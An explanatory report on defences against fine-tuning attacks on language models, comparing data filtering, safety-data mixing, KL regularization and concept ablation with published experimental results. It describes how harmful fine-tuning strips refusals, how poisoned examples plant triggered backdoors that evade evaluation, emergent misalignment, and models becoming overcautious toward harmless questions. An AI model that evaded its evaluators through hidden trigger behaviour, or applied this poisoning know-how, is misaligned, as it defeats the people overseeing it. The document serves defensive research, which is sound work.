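# Filtering, concept ablation, safety-data mixing and regularization as defences against fine-tuning attacks: what each can and cannot remove

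## What does a fine-tuning attack change, and where can a defender step in?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. A company collects examples of the prompts it expects and the answers it wants, then trains a general-purpose model on them until it answers that way. This takes little data; OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty.

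In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker chooses or alters the training data so that fine-tuning removes the model's safety behaviour or plants a new behaviour in it. Whoever runs the training can intervene during training in four ways: remove suspect examples (filtering), add good ones (data mixing), penalise drift away from a model known to be safe (regularization), or block a concept inside the network (concept ablation).

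### How training puts refusals in and takes them out

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Training compares those probabilities with the answer in the example and computes a number called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

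Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch of examples, often thousands of times.

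Developers train safety behaviour in much the same way. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. The simplest is fine-tuning on demonstrations that pair harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Any of these methods produces a safety-tuned model, which refuses a harmful request by assigning a high probability to the opening words of a refusal. That probability depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, so later training can lower it again.

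Much fine-tuning leaves most of the weights frozen. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, giving $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and the rank $r$ is their shared narrow dimension. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is under one per cent. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends the method to customers as faster and more affordable. The low rank restricts how each matrix can change, but the changes it allows are enough to undo refusals.

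### Three kinds of damage

The loss of refusals is the oldest and best-documented harm from fine-tuning attacks. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the guardrails in two models. The models then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds not in the examples. The researchers thought fine-tuning had taught the models nothing new, but had removed a guardrail and exposed what the models could already do. If they are right, a defender can aim specifically to preserve the refusals that the safety-tuned model already had.

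In emergent misalignment, a model trained on data that are bad in one narrow way, such as insecure code, goes on to behave badly across unrelated subjects. It may give malicious advice or express hostility to people. A list of forbidden requests does not describe this harm well, because innocent questions can also get bad answers.

The remaining harm is a planted behaviour. It may be a trait, such as a preference or a bias, that shows in ordinary use, or a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers once pictured a trigger as a fixed string but now have to include themes, languages and even patterns in the model's numerical input. They suggest treating a trigger as a class of conditions. The wider range of triggers makes the defender's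 position considerably worse, because a test can reveal the behaviour only if it meets the condition. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) likewise warns that, during evaluation, a compromised model may look entirely benign until it receives an input that only the attacker knows.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no one is attacking it. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that purely benign fine-tuning samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. They use the term "safety alignment drift" for any broad shift away from the original safety policy, including starting to refuse harmless requests as well as ceasing to refuse harmful ones. The cross-entropy loss helps explain why this happens. It measures how well the model reproduces the customer's answers, and if the customer sells insurance or sorts invoices, those answers include no refusals,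 so the loss does not rise when the model's refusals weaken.

A provider who finds that a model's safety has weakened therefore cannot infer that the customer was malicious, and a small drop may just be noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints, fine-tuned from two base models on two datasets, to see how much safety scores vary when only incidental things change, such as the random seed or the randomness in how a model picks its words. A gain of a few points is evidence that a defence works only if it exceeds this variation.

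### Where each defence enters the training run

Each defence acts at a particular stage of a training run. Filtering happens before the run starts. The defender scores every example and removes or down-weights those judged harmful. Data mixing keeps every example and mixes in safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, or ordinary harmless conversations, so that some of the updates push the model towards good behaviour.

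Regularization changes the loss. Its usual form here is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the safety-tuned model, the reference model, and runs it on the same text as the model in training. The total loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\text{model in training},\ \text{reference model})$$

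where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. At a very high $\beta$ the model hardly moves and the customer has paid for nothing.

Concept ablation acts deeper in, on the activations, which are the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. If $h$ is an activation and $v$ a concept direction of length one, ablation replaces $h$ with

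$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

which leaves everything in $h$ except the part along $v$. The model then has to fit the training data without that concept, so the updates have less reason to build on it. Preventive steering works at the same place but adds a multiple of $v$ in place of subtracting it. With the unwanted concept already supplied from outside, the weights need not learn to produce it. In either case the defender takes the intervention away once training is over.

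Each defence presupposes that the defender already has something in hand.

| Defence | Where it acts | What the defender must already have | When that is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The dataset, before training | A test that recognises bad examples, and permission to read the data | No single example looks bad |
| Data mixing | The dataset, during training | Examples of the good behaviour | The examples do not cover the situation in which the bad behaviour appears |
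| Regularization (KL penalty) | The loss | A trusted reference model | The reference model has the fault itself, or the customer's task requires a large change |
| Concept ablation | The activations | A known direction for the unwanted concept | Nobody has thought of the concept, or the direction captures only part of it |

A provider may not have the permission listed in the first row. Akram and colleagues note that privacy, contractual or operational constraints may prevent it from inspecting all the data its customers upload. A KL penalty can be applied without judging any example, which is one reason to use it, but it cannot distinguish a harmful change from the one the customer asked for.

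### What commercial services check

Commercial fine-tuning services mostly check the training data before the run and the finished model after it. According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, as of June 2026 the company tested each finished model in thirteen categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, illicit advice, sexual content and propaganda. OpenAI blocks deployment of a model that falls below the pass threshold for any category. It evidently screens training files as well, though the guide's account of these checks covers only the finished model. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer's post on the company's forum, quotes an error message rejecting a file for containing too many examples that violate usage policies.

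OpenAI is phasing out this self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations*, the company closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. Active customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027, and models they have already trained stay available until OpenAI retires the base model.

Microsoft's documentation is the clearest about checking both the training data and the trained model. The November 2025 version of *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which still named GPT-4o and GPT-4, described a scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan found content above a set severity, the job failed before training began. After training, an automated system held simulated conversations with the new model, looked for the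 same four kinds of content, and blocked deployment if it found too much. Customers could not change the thresholds.

Amazon puts more of its effort into the period when the fine-tuned model is in use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (April 2026 version) says that classifiers may check the inputs and outputs of models fine-tuned on Bedrock, and that automated tests can fail a fine-tuning job if the model's responses break the base model provider's terms. By August, AWS had added that it may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. Thinking Machines, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, commits to less. Its *Service Terms of Use*, as of June 2026, reserve a right to monitor customers' content but disclaim any obligation to do so.

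These checks are best at detecting lost refusals. A model that has begun to answer harmful requests will produce violent or illicit text when a tester asks for it, and a content classifier can count the failures. Emergent misalignment fits the categories less well. Deception, for example, is not one of OpenAI's thirteen. A backdoored model can pass every check if no test prompt contains the trigger. After checking a finished model, the provider can only accept or reject all of it, whereas the four training-time defences aim to keep what the customer wanted and exclude the rest.

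### When the developer no longer runs the training

All four defences require control of the training run, but many attackers don't use a run that the defender controls. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: putting examples into somebody's training data, reading and changing the weights directly, publishing a compromised adapter (a file of LoRA additions) for others to download, and uploading data to a fine-tuning service. The defender can filter, mix, regularize or ablate when the attacker supplies data to a run that the defender operates, but not when an adapter from a sharing site has already been trained or when the attacker trains a model with open weights.

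Developers have tried to build protection into models before releasing their weights. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen such defences in *A Few Steps Further* and sorted them by their intended effect on an attacker. Some are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Others let it learn the behaviour but are meant to wreck its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

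The paper's main argument is that these methods prepare the model only for attacks of limited size. One family trains the model to stay safe under any shift $\delta$ of its weights or activations up to a fixed size, by minimising the worst-case loss, $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary safety-training loss and $\Delta$ is the set of shifts allowed for. Another simulates one or more steps of a harmful fine-tuning run and trains the model to remain safe afterwards. The attacker moves second and can keep training until the model is outside the region the defender prepared for.

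To test this, Zloczower and colleagues built six of the defences into four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They attacked each defended model with LoRA fine-tuning, making three passes through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They ran the attack at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, for a total of 72 defended runs. An automated judge scored the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts from 0 (useless to a person with harmful aims) to 1 (fully useful).

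In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release, with a mean rise of 0.372 in its harmfulness score. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, three passes of training erased almost all of the difference between the defended and undefended models. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

"More harmful than at release" is a low bar, though, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, which concentrates safety training on the examples the model forgets most easily, kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But it also reduced accuracy. Before the attack began, that model answered 42.5 per cent of general-knowledge and reasoning questions correctly, against 66.4 per cent for the undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness under VAA rose to 0.363 and then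 fell to 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent, leaving the attacker with a model of little use. The defences sometimes spoiled the attack, but in most runs they only delayed it.

Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run and one attack dataset, and they tested none of the defences that try to remove harmful information from the activations. Their attack was also finite, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer one. But the attack was simple and not tailored to any of the defences.

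A provider that keeps the weights can apply a KL penalty or an ablation at every training step, however long the run, and can stop the run. It loses this advantage if it gives the finished weights to the customer, who can then resume training without the penalty.

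## What can filtering the training data remove?

Some filters classify a training example as harmful based on its text, and others based on how training on it would change the model.

### Reading each example

The simplest filter uses a moderation model, a classifier that takes a prompt and its answer and returns a probability that they break a policy. The provider deletes every example that scores above a chosen threshold. A general-purpose language model with written instructions, called an LLM judge, can do the same job. Neither needs access to the model the customer wants to train.

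In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two moderation models as filters. They added 100 openly harmful question-and-answer pairs to 1,000 dialogue summaries and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture. Without a filter, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful test prompts the model complied with from 4 to 98 per cent. Filtering with OpenAI's moderation model reduced the share to 75 per cent, and filtering with Meta's Llama Guard reduced it to 7 per cent.

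The ranking of the two filters reversed on a second dataset, whose 100 bad examples contained nothing openly harmful but still weakened refusals. The model trained on the unfiltered data complied with 75 per cent of harmful prompts on average. OpenAI's filter reduced this to 29 per cent and Llama Guard to 53 per cent, with wide variation between runs. Both tools screen for harmful content, so they had little to detect in these examples.

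### How many harmful examples get through

Even an accurate filter misses some harmful examples. If a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the good ones will miss 10 harmful examples and flag 294 good ones.

| | Harmful | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
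| Deleted | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Kept | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |

About 60 per cent of the deleted examples are good, because good examples outnumbered harmful ones by 49 to 1 before filtering. Losing 3 per cent of the good data is usually tolerable, unless the wrongly deleted examples are mostly in one subject the customer needs, such as medicine. The ten harmful examples that the filter missed matter more, and whether ten is too many depends on the kind of damage they can do.

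Ten harmful examples can be enough to make a model lose its refusals, as in the attack that the Stanford policy brief described, though that model trained on nothing else. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of mixing harmful examples with harmless ones. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples for twenty passes. With no harmful examples, 1.3 per cent of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. The figure was 21.9 per cent with 50 harmful examples, 33.7 per cent with 100 and 61.7 per cent with 200. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives about 5 per cent for ten harmful examples, but the true relationship may not be linear in that range.

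The ten harmful examples that survive the filter are also mixed with 9,500 good examples instead of 1,000, and it is unclear how much that helps. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) held the harmful share at 20 per cent and found that models lost more safety as the dataset grew. The percentage of harmful data is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose.

Emergent misalignment seems to require more examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, then asked it unrelated questions. Training on 1 per cent of a set (59 examples) produced little broad misalignment, while 5 per cent produced about as much as the full set. This suggests that ten examples would also produce little, but repetition matters too. When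 the researchers repeated the 59 most influential examples until the model had received as many updates as in a full run, most of the misalignment returned. Repeating the 59 least influential examples in the same way had almost no effect.

Other experiments used a much larger share of bad data than 10 in 9,516. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reported that GPT-4o's safety and technical performance dropped dramatically when 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and found that, when a system prompt set up a coding context, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose.

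Clean data give almost no protection against backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service. In a separate pretraining experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not, so some minimum exists. But that experiment tested a different behaviour at a different stage of training, so it does not show that ten poisoned examples would be safe in fine-tuning.

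This makes large uploads harder to protect. If the same customer sent 100,000 examples, again with 2 per cent contamination, the same filter would leave 100 harmful ones. The share would still be about 0.1 per cent, but the model would have ten times as many harmful examples from which to learn a backdoor.

### Scoring an example by its effect on refusals

Some filters try to estimate how each example would affect the model's safety. Measuring this exactly would mean training the model with and without the example, then comparing the safety of the two versions. For 10,000 examples, that would take 10,001 training runs.

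GradShield, the filter that Hu, Huang and colleagues built, replaces those runs with a calculation on gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases. GradShield needs one gradient for the loss on the training example and another for a simple measure of refusal, $S$. To get $S$, the program gives the model a harmful prompt and takes its raw score for starting the answer with "I", as in "I cannot help", minus its raw score for starting with "Sure". The harmfulness score of an example $x$ is

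$$\text{score}(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the safety-tuned model's weights and $g$ is the rule by which the training program turns a gradient into an update. Training moves the weights against the first gradient, because it is trying to lower the loss. If the two gradients point the same way, that movement also lowers $S$, so the model becomes more likely to begin with "Sure". Such an example gets a high score.

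Hu, Huang and colleagues prove that, at small learning rates, the average of this product over a training run approximates the exact comparison. In practice they calculate the product once, before training, with a single harmful prompt. Scoring the whole dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning.

The provider first fine-tunes on all the data, tests the model, and keeps it if it is safe. Otherwise, the provider scores the examples, fits one or two bell curves to the scores to choose a threshold, deletes the examples above it, and fine-tunes again from the safety-tuned model. The provider can adjust the threshold and repeat until the model passes both safety and usefulness tests, or reject the job.

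GradShield cut compliance with harmful prompts to 1 per cent on both the openly harmful dataset and the less obvious one, and left the quality of the summaries about the same. It worked less well when half or more of the data was harmful. With half the data harmful, compliance was 26 per cent after one round of filtering and 1 per cent after a second. With 90 per cent harmful, it was still 25 per cent after two rounds.

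GradShield relies on a safety test that Hu, Huang and colleagues assume is accurate. They exclude backdoors from their scope, but a backdoored model could pass the first test, and the filtering would then never begin.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether filtering works better when examples are chosen by their estimated influence on the model rather than by how harmful they appear. After training on bad career advice, their OLMo model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Deleting a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Deleting the fifth of examples with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40 per cent, and deleting the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55 per cent. Deleting the fifth rated most harmful by WildGuard, a moderation model, made no significant difference.

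They then trained on an even mixture of good and bad advice. Given a random bad example and a random good one, WildGuard ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence worked at least as well. A classifier can therefore find bad examples very accurately but be poor at ranking them by how much damage they do.

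Influence scores are better suited to diagnosing a bad dataset than to screening a new one, because Paulo and colleagues needed answers from an already misaligned model to calculate them. The rankings also varied between models. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but those from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and some correlations were negative on the other two subjects. A provider that cleans a dataset for one model may therefore have to score it again for the next.

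### Measuring the push towards compliance

Fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes makes a model much less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 that researchers had trained with direct preference optimization until it complied with none of the harmful prompts in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. A moderation model would have found little or nothing to delete from these examples, but compliance rose to 67 per cent. Using 5,000 examples raised it only one more point.

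Other safety-tuned models withstand fine-tuning much better. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and its compliance on the same benchmark fell from 8 per cent to 5. The difference may depend on how thoroughly each model had learned to refuse before fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the activations of models that benign fine-tuning had made less safe. The models still clearly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in their activations, but the activations had moved along a direction that separates complying from refusing. DataShield therefore scores each training example by how far it would push the model in that direction.

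The program first takes 100 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies, $y^{\text{accept}}$, and one that refuses, $y^{\text{refuse}}$. It runs them through the model and averages the activations over the words of each answer, which gives $h(x, y)$. The compliance direction is the difference between the two group averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{accept}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

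It calculates this at every layer and keeps the layer where the two groups lie furthest apart relative to the spread within them. That was layer 14 in the two Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. After scaling $v$ to length one, it scores each training prompt $x$ by comparing the customer's answer $y'$ with the answer $y$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(x, y') - h(x, y)\big) \cdot v$$

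If the customer's answer lies at 3.0 along the compliance direction and the model's own answer at 1.2, the score is 1.8. The model's own value is subtracted because a safety-tuned model already answers most ordinary questions, and it learns nothing new from an example that repeats this behaviour. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so in practice Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the prompt in place of $h(x, y)$.

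The same subtraction works with other concept directions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) uses it to screen data for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. An example scores high when its answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would. The provider has to choose the traits in advance.

DataShield ranks examples well. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Dolly, another public set of instructions, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. The model then complied with 91 per cent of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, compared with 37 per cent after training on 1,000 random examples and 13 per cent before any fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples instead, it complied with 2 per cent.

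Filtering a realistic dataset achieved much less. Deleting the worst fifth of 10,000 Dolly examples reduced compliance from 79 per cent to 60. For Llama-3.1 on Alpaca, compliance fell from 62 per cent to 33, still three times the level before fine-tuning. DataShield beat four other filters in these tests, so a poor choice of filter doesn't explain the weak results. The push towards compliance seems to be spread across the dataset rather than concentrated in a small group of examples that could be removed. Fine-tuning on the remaining 8,000 examples also involved far more training than fine-tuning on the 1,000 safest ones.

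### Learning the weights during training

A provider can also down-weight suspect examples while training is under way. Hu, Shen and colleagues do this with their Bayesian Data Scheduler. The provider supplies a set of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and the model trains on these together with the customer's data. Each customer example $i$ has an adjustable number $w_i$, which determines its share $\sigma_i$ of the total weight. If $\ell_i$ is the model's current loss on that example, the program changes $w_i$ in proportion to

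$$-\sigma_i\Big(\ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k\Big)$$

The sum is the weighted average loss over all the customer's examples. Training shifts weight from examples with above-average loss to those with below-average loss. Harmful examples contradict the safe answers the model is learning at the same time, so their loss tends to stay high and their weight falls. The model then learns even less from them. The method is Bayesian because it treats the example weights and the model's parameters as unknowns to infer from both datasets. It adds a little random noise at each step to sample from their plausible values.

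In the Llama-2-7B experiment behind the dose-response figures above, the scheduler kept unsafe answers between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent at every share of harmful training examples from zero to 100 per cent. Accuracy on the customer's task, judging whether film reviews were positive, stayed at about 93 per cent whenever the training data included examples of that task. The scheduler worked almost as well with 100 safety examples as with 1,000.

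When 100 per cent of the customer data is harmful, the scheduler has no good customer data to favour, so the safety examples must account for much of the protection. The method is therefore partly data mixing, and it also depends on the harmful data conflicting with the safety examples. Examples that plant a preference for some product, for instance, may not conflict with a refusal to help with a crime, and the formula would then not reduce their weight. Nguyen and colleagues also down-weight harmful examples during training, but identify them using the model's existing safety behaviour.

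### Removing knowledge during pretraining

The filters described so far are meant to preserve refusals in a model that may already know the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the knowledge out by removing material related to biological threats from the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language and facts.

The filtering pipeline checked each document against a list of technical terms. Any document containing at least two of them went to a small classifier, which assessed whether the text was about the unwanted subject or merely used its vocabulary. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents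 in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when the questions came without the answer options. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

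The filtered models also held up under fine-tuning attacks better than any of the alternatives tested. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

An experiment with harmless data helps explain the difference. One of the alternatives, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its activations become scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models so much specialised biology so fast, so the knowledge must have survived in their weights, and the fine-tuning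 must have only disturbed whatever was blocking it.

A suppressed behaviour is easy to restore because the model can already perform it, as the Stanford brief suggested of lost refusals, and a few examples on one subject can remove the block on many others. Missing knowledge is harder to restore because it consists of many separate facts, and learning one does not supply the rest. The attacker has to find text containing those facts and train the model on enough of it to learn them.

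Filtering makes an attack harder but not impossible. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper makes a stronger claim, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after more training. The experiments covered one subject, one size of model and multiple-choice questions, so they support a more modest conclusion than his.

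Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the models were both fine-tuned and given the passages.

Filtering also does not seem to work for general dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another group that had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the pretraining data, and found that these models were not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning attacks. They suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model does not need any particular fact that a filter could remove to be rude or willing to help with a harmful request.

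### Harm that no single example contains

Judging examples one at a time works best when each is entirely good or entirely bad. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that two moderation models blocked far fewer examples when the harm was inside otherwise benign ones, and proposed a penalty that works token by token. A second method called DataShield (*DataShield*, 2026), unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' filter, deletes the riskiest examples and masks risky segments in the others, so the customer keeps the useful part.

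Masking still requires a harmful segment, which some harmful datasets don't have. A slight bias toward flattering answers across thousands of human preference judgements can teach a model to flatter, even though each judgement looks reasonable. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that contain no reference to it.

Scores based on an example's effect can also miss such harm. Suppose 200 examples all teach the same bad lesson and 50 would be enough to teach it. Deleting any one of them changes nothing, so the exact with-and-without comparison gives each a score near zero, even though deleting all 200 would prevent the harm. GradShield avoids this problem by scoring every example against the model before fine-tuning, when no example has had any effect yet. But it still scores examples separately, so it can miss harm that arises only when certain examples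 act together. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their influence scores.

GradShield and DataShield (Zhang et al.) also measure only whether an example makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. An example that teaches some other bad behaviour can score low on both and stay in the dataset.

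## Does mixing in safety data remove a bad lesson or hide it?

A filter removes only the bad examples it catches, but a provider can mix in safety data even when no example looks worth deleting. A few hundred safety examples can be enough to keep a model refusing harmful requests. But the model can learn from them without unlearning what the bad examples taught it, and it may then behave well only on prompts that do not resemble the bad data.

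### Two losses added together

With mixing, the training program minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

Each term is the average cross-entropy loss on one set of examples, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the safety term. If the provider shuffles the two sets together, $\lambda$ equals the number of safety examples divided by the number of customer examples.

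The customer's data and the safety data conflict when they contain the same kind of prompt. For example, the customer's data may pair harmful requests with compliant answers, while the safety data pair similar requests with refusals. No model can fit both, so the result depends on which set has more influence.

When the prompts differ, the model can fit both the good and the bad examples. Suppose one example in five is bad, and the good and bad answers differ in a single word. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt gets its lowest average loss, about 0.50 at that word, by giving the bad word a probability of 0.2. A model that can distinguish them, and gives the word that appears in each example a probability of 0.99, has a loss of about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model to make the bad behaviour depend on whatever separates the bad examples from the good ones, such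 as a subject or a format. If every example were bad, the model could reach the same low loss by behaving badly everywhere.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. A small set of bad examples failed to plant a backdoor on its own, but planted a reliable one when the training data also included clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in language models and in an image classifier. The paper's explanation, illustrated with a toy model, is that the bad examples alone don't establish which feature the behaviour is tied to, and adding the clean examples resolves the ambiguity.

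### Keeping the refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested plain mixing without an attacker. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model, on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples made the model's answers substantially less harmful and barely changed its scores on three standard benchmarks. Later papers call this method SafeInstr.

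The protection depended on how the safety examples were worded. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased them as questions ("How do I...?"), the model complied more often with harmful requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to..."). Too many safety examples also made the model overcautious. With 2,000, it responded this way to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, like how to kill weeds.

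*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a similar benefit for Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already been through safety training. The researchers fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems together with 2,483 safety examples written by Bianchi and colleagues. The model's compliance with two sets of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, but those requests resembled the safety examples.

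Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, dealt with customer data that do contain harmful examples. Their program alternates between the two sets, taking some steps on the safety data and then some on the customer's. They found that a long run of steps on the customer's data pulled the model away from what it had learned on the safety data. Lisa therefore adds a penalty on the distance the weights have moved since the last switch. During the customer's turn, for example, the program minimises

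$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{switch}} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_{\text{switch}}$ is the set of weights at the end of the safety turn and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and used a moderation model to count the unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Without a defence, 51.6 per cent of answers were unsafe, compared with 34.6 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. Alternating 100 steps on safety data with 900 on customer data reduced the figure only to 49.0 per cent. Adding the penalty reduced it to 40.2 per cent, which reversed about two-thirds of the increase caused by the harmful examples.

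Most of that protection seems to come from the penalty. When Huang and colleagues kept the penalty and dropped the safety data, unsafe answers averaged 32.5 per cent across five proportions of harmful data, compared with 39.6 per cent with both. However, accuracy on the customer's task fell from 94.8 to 87.0 per cent. The penalty limits how far the weights move, which is a form of regularization, so Lisa's results make its safety data look more effective than they are.

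Lisa also reduced the harm from examples that slipped past a filter. When half the data was harmful, a moderation filter followed by ordinary fine-tuning left 41.2 per cent of answers unsafe, compared with 33.7 per cent for the same filter followed by Lisa.

### How much safety data is enough?

Hu, Shen and colleagues use a scheduler that gives suspect examples less weight during training. They object that mixing leaves every harmful example at full weight. The provider would have to add more safety data as the harmful share grows, but it does not know that share.

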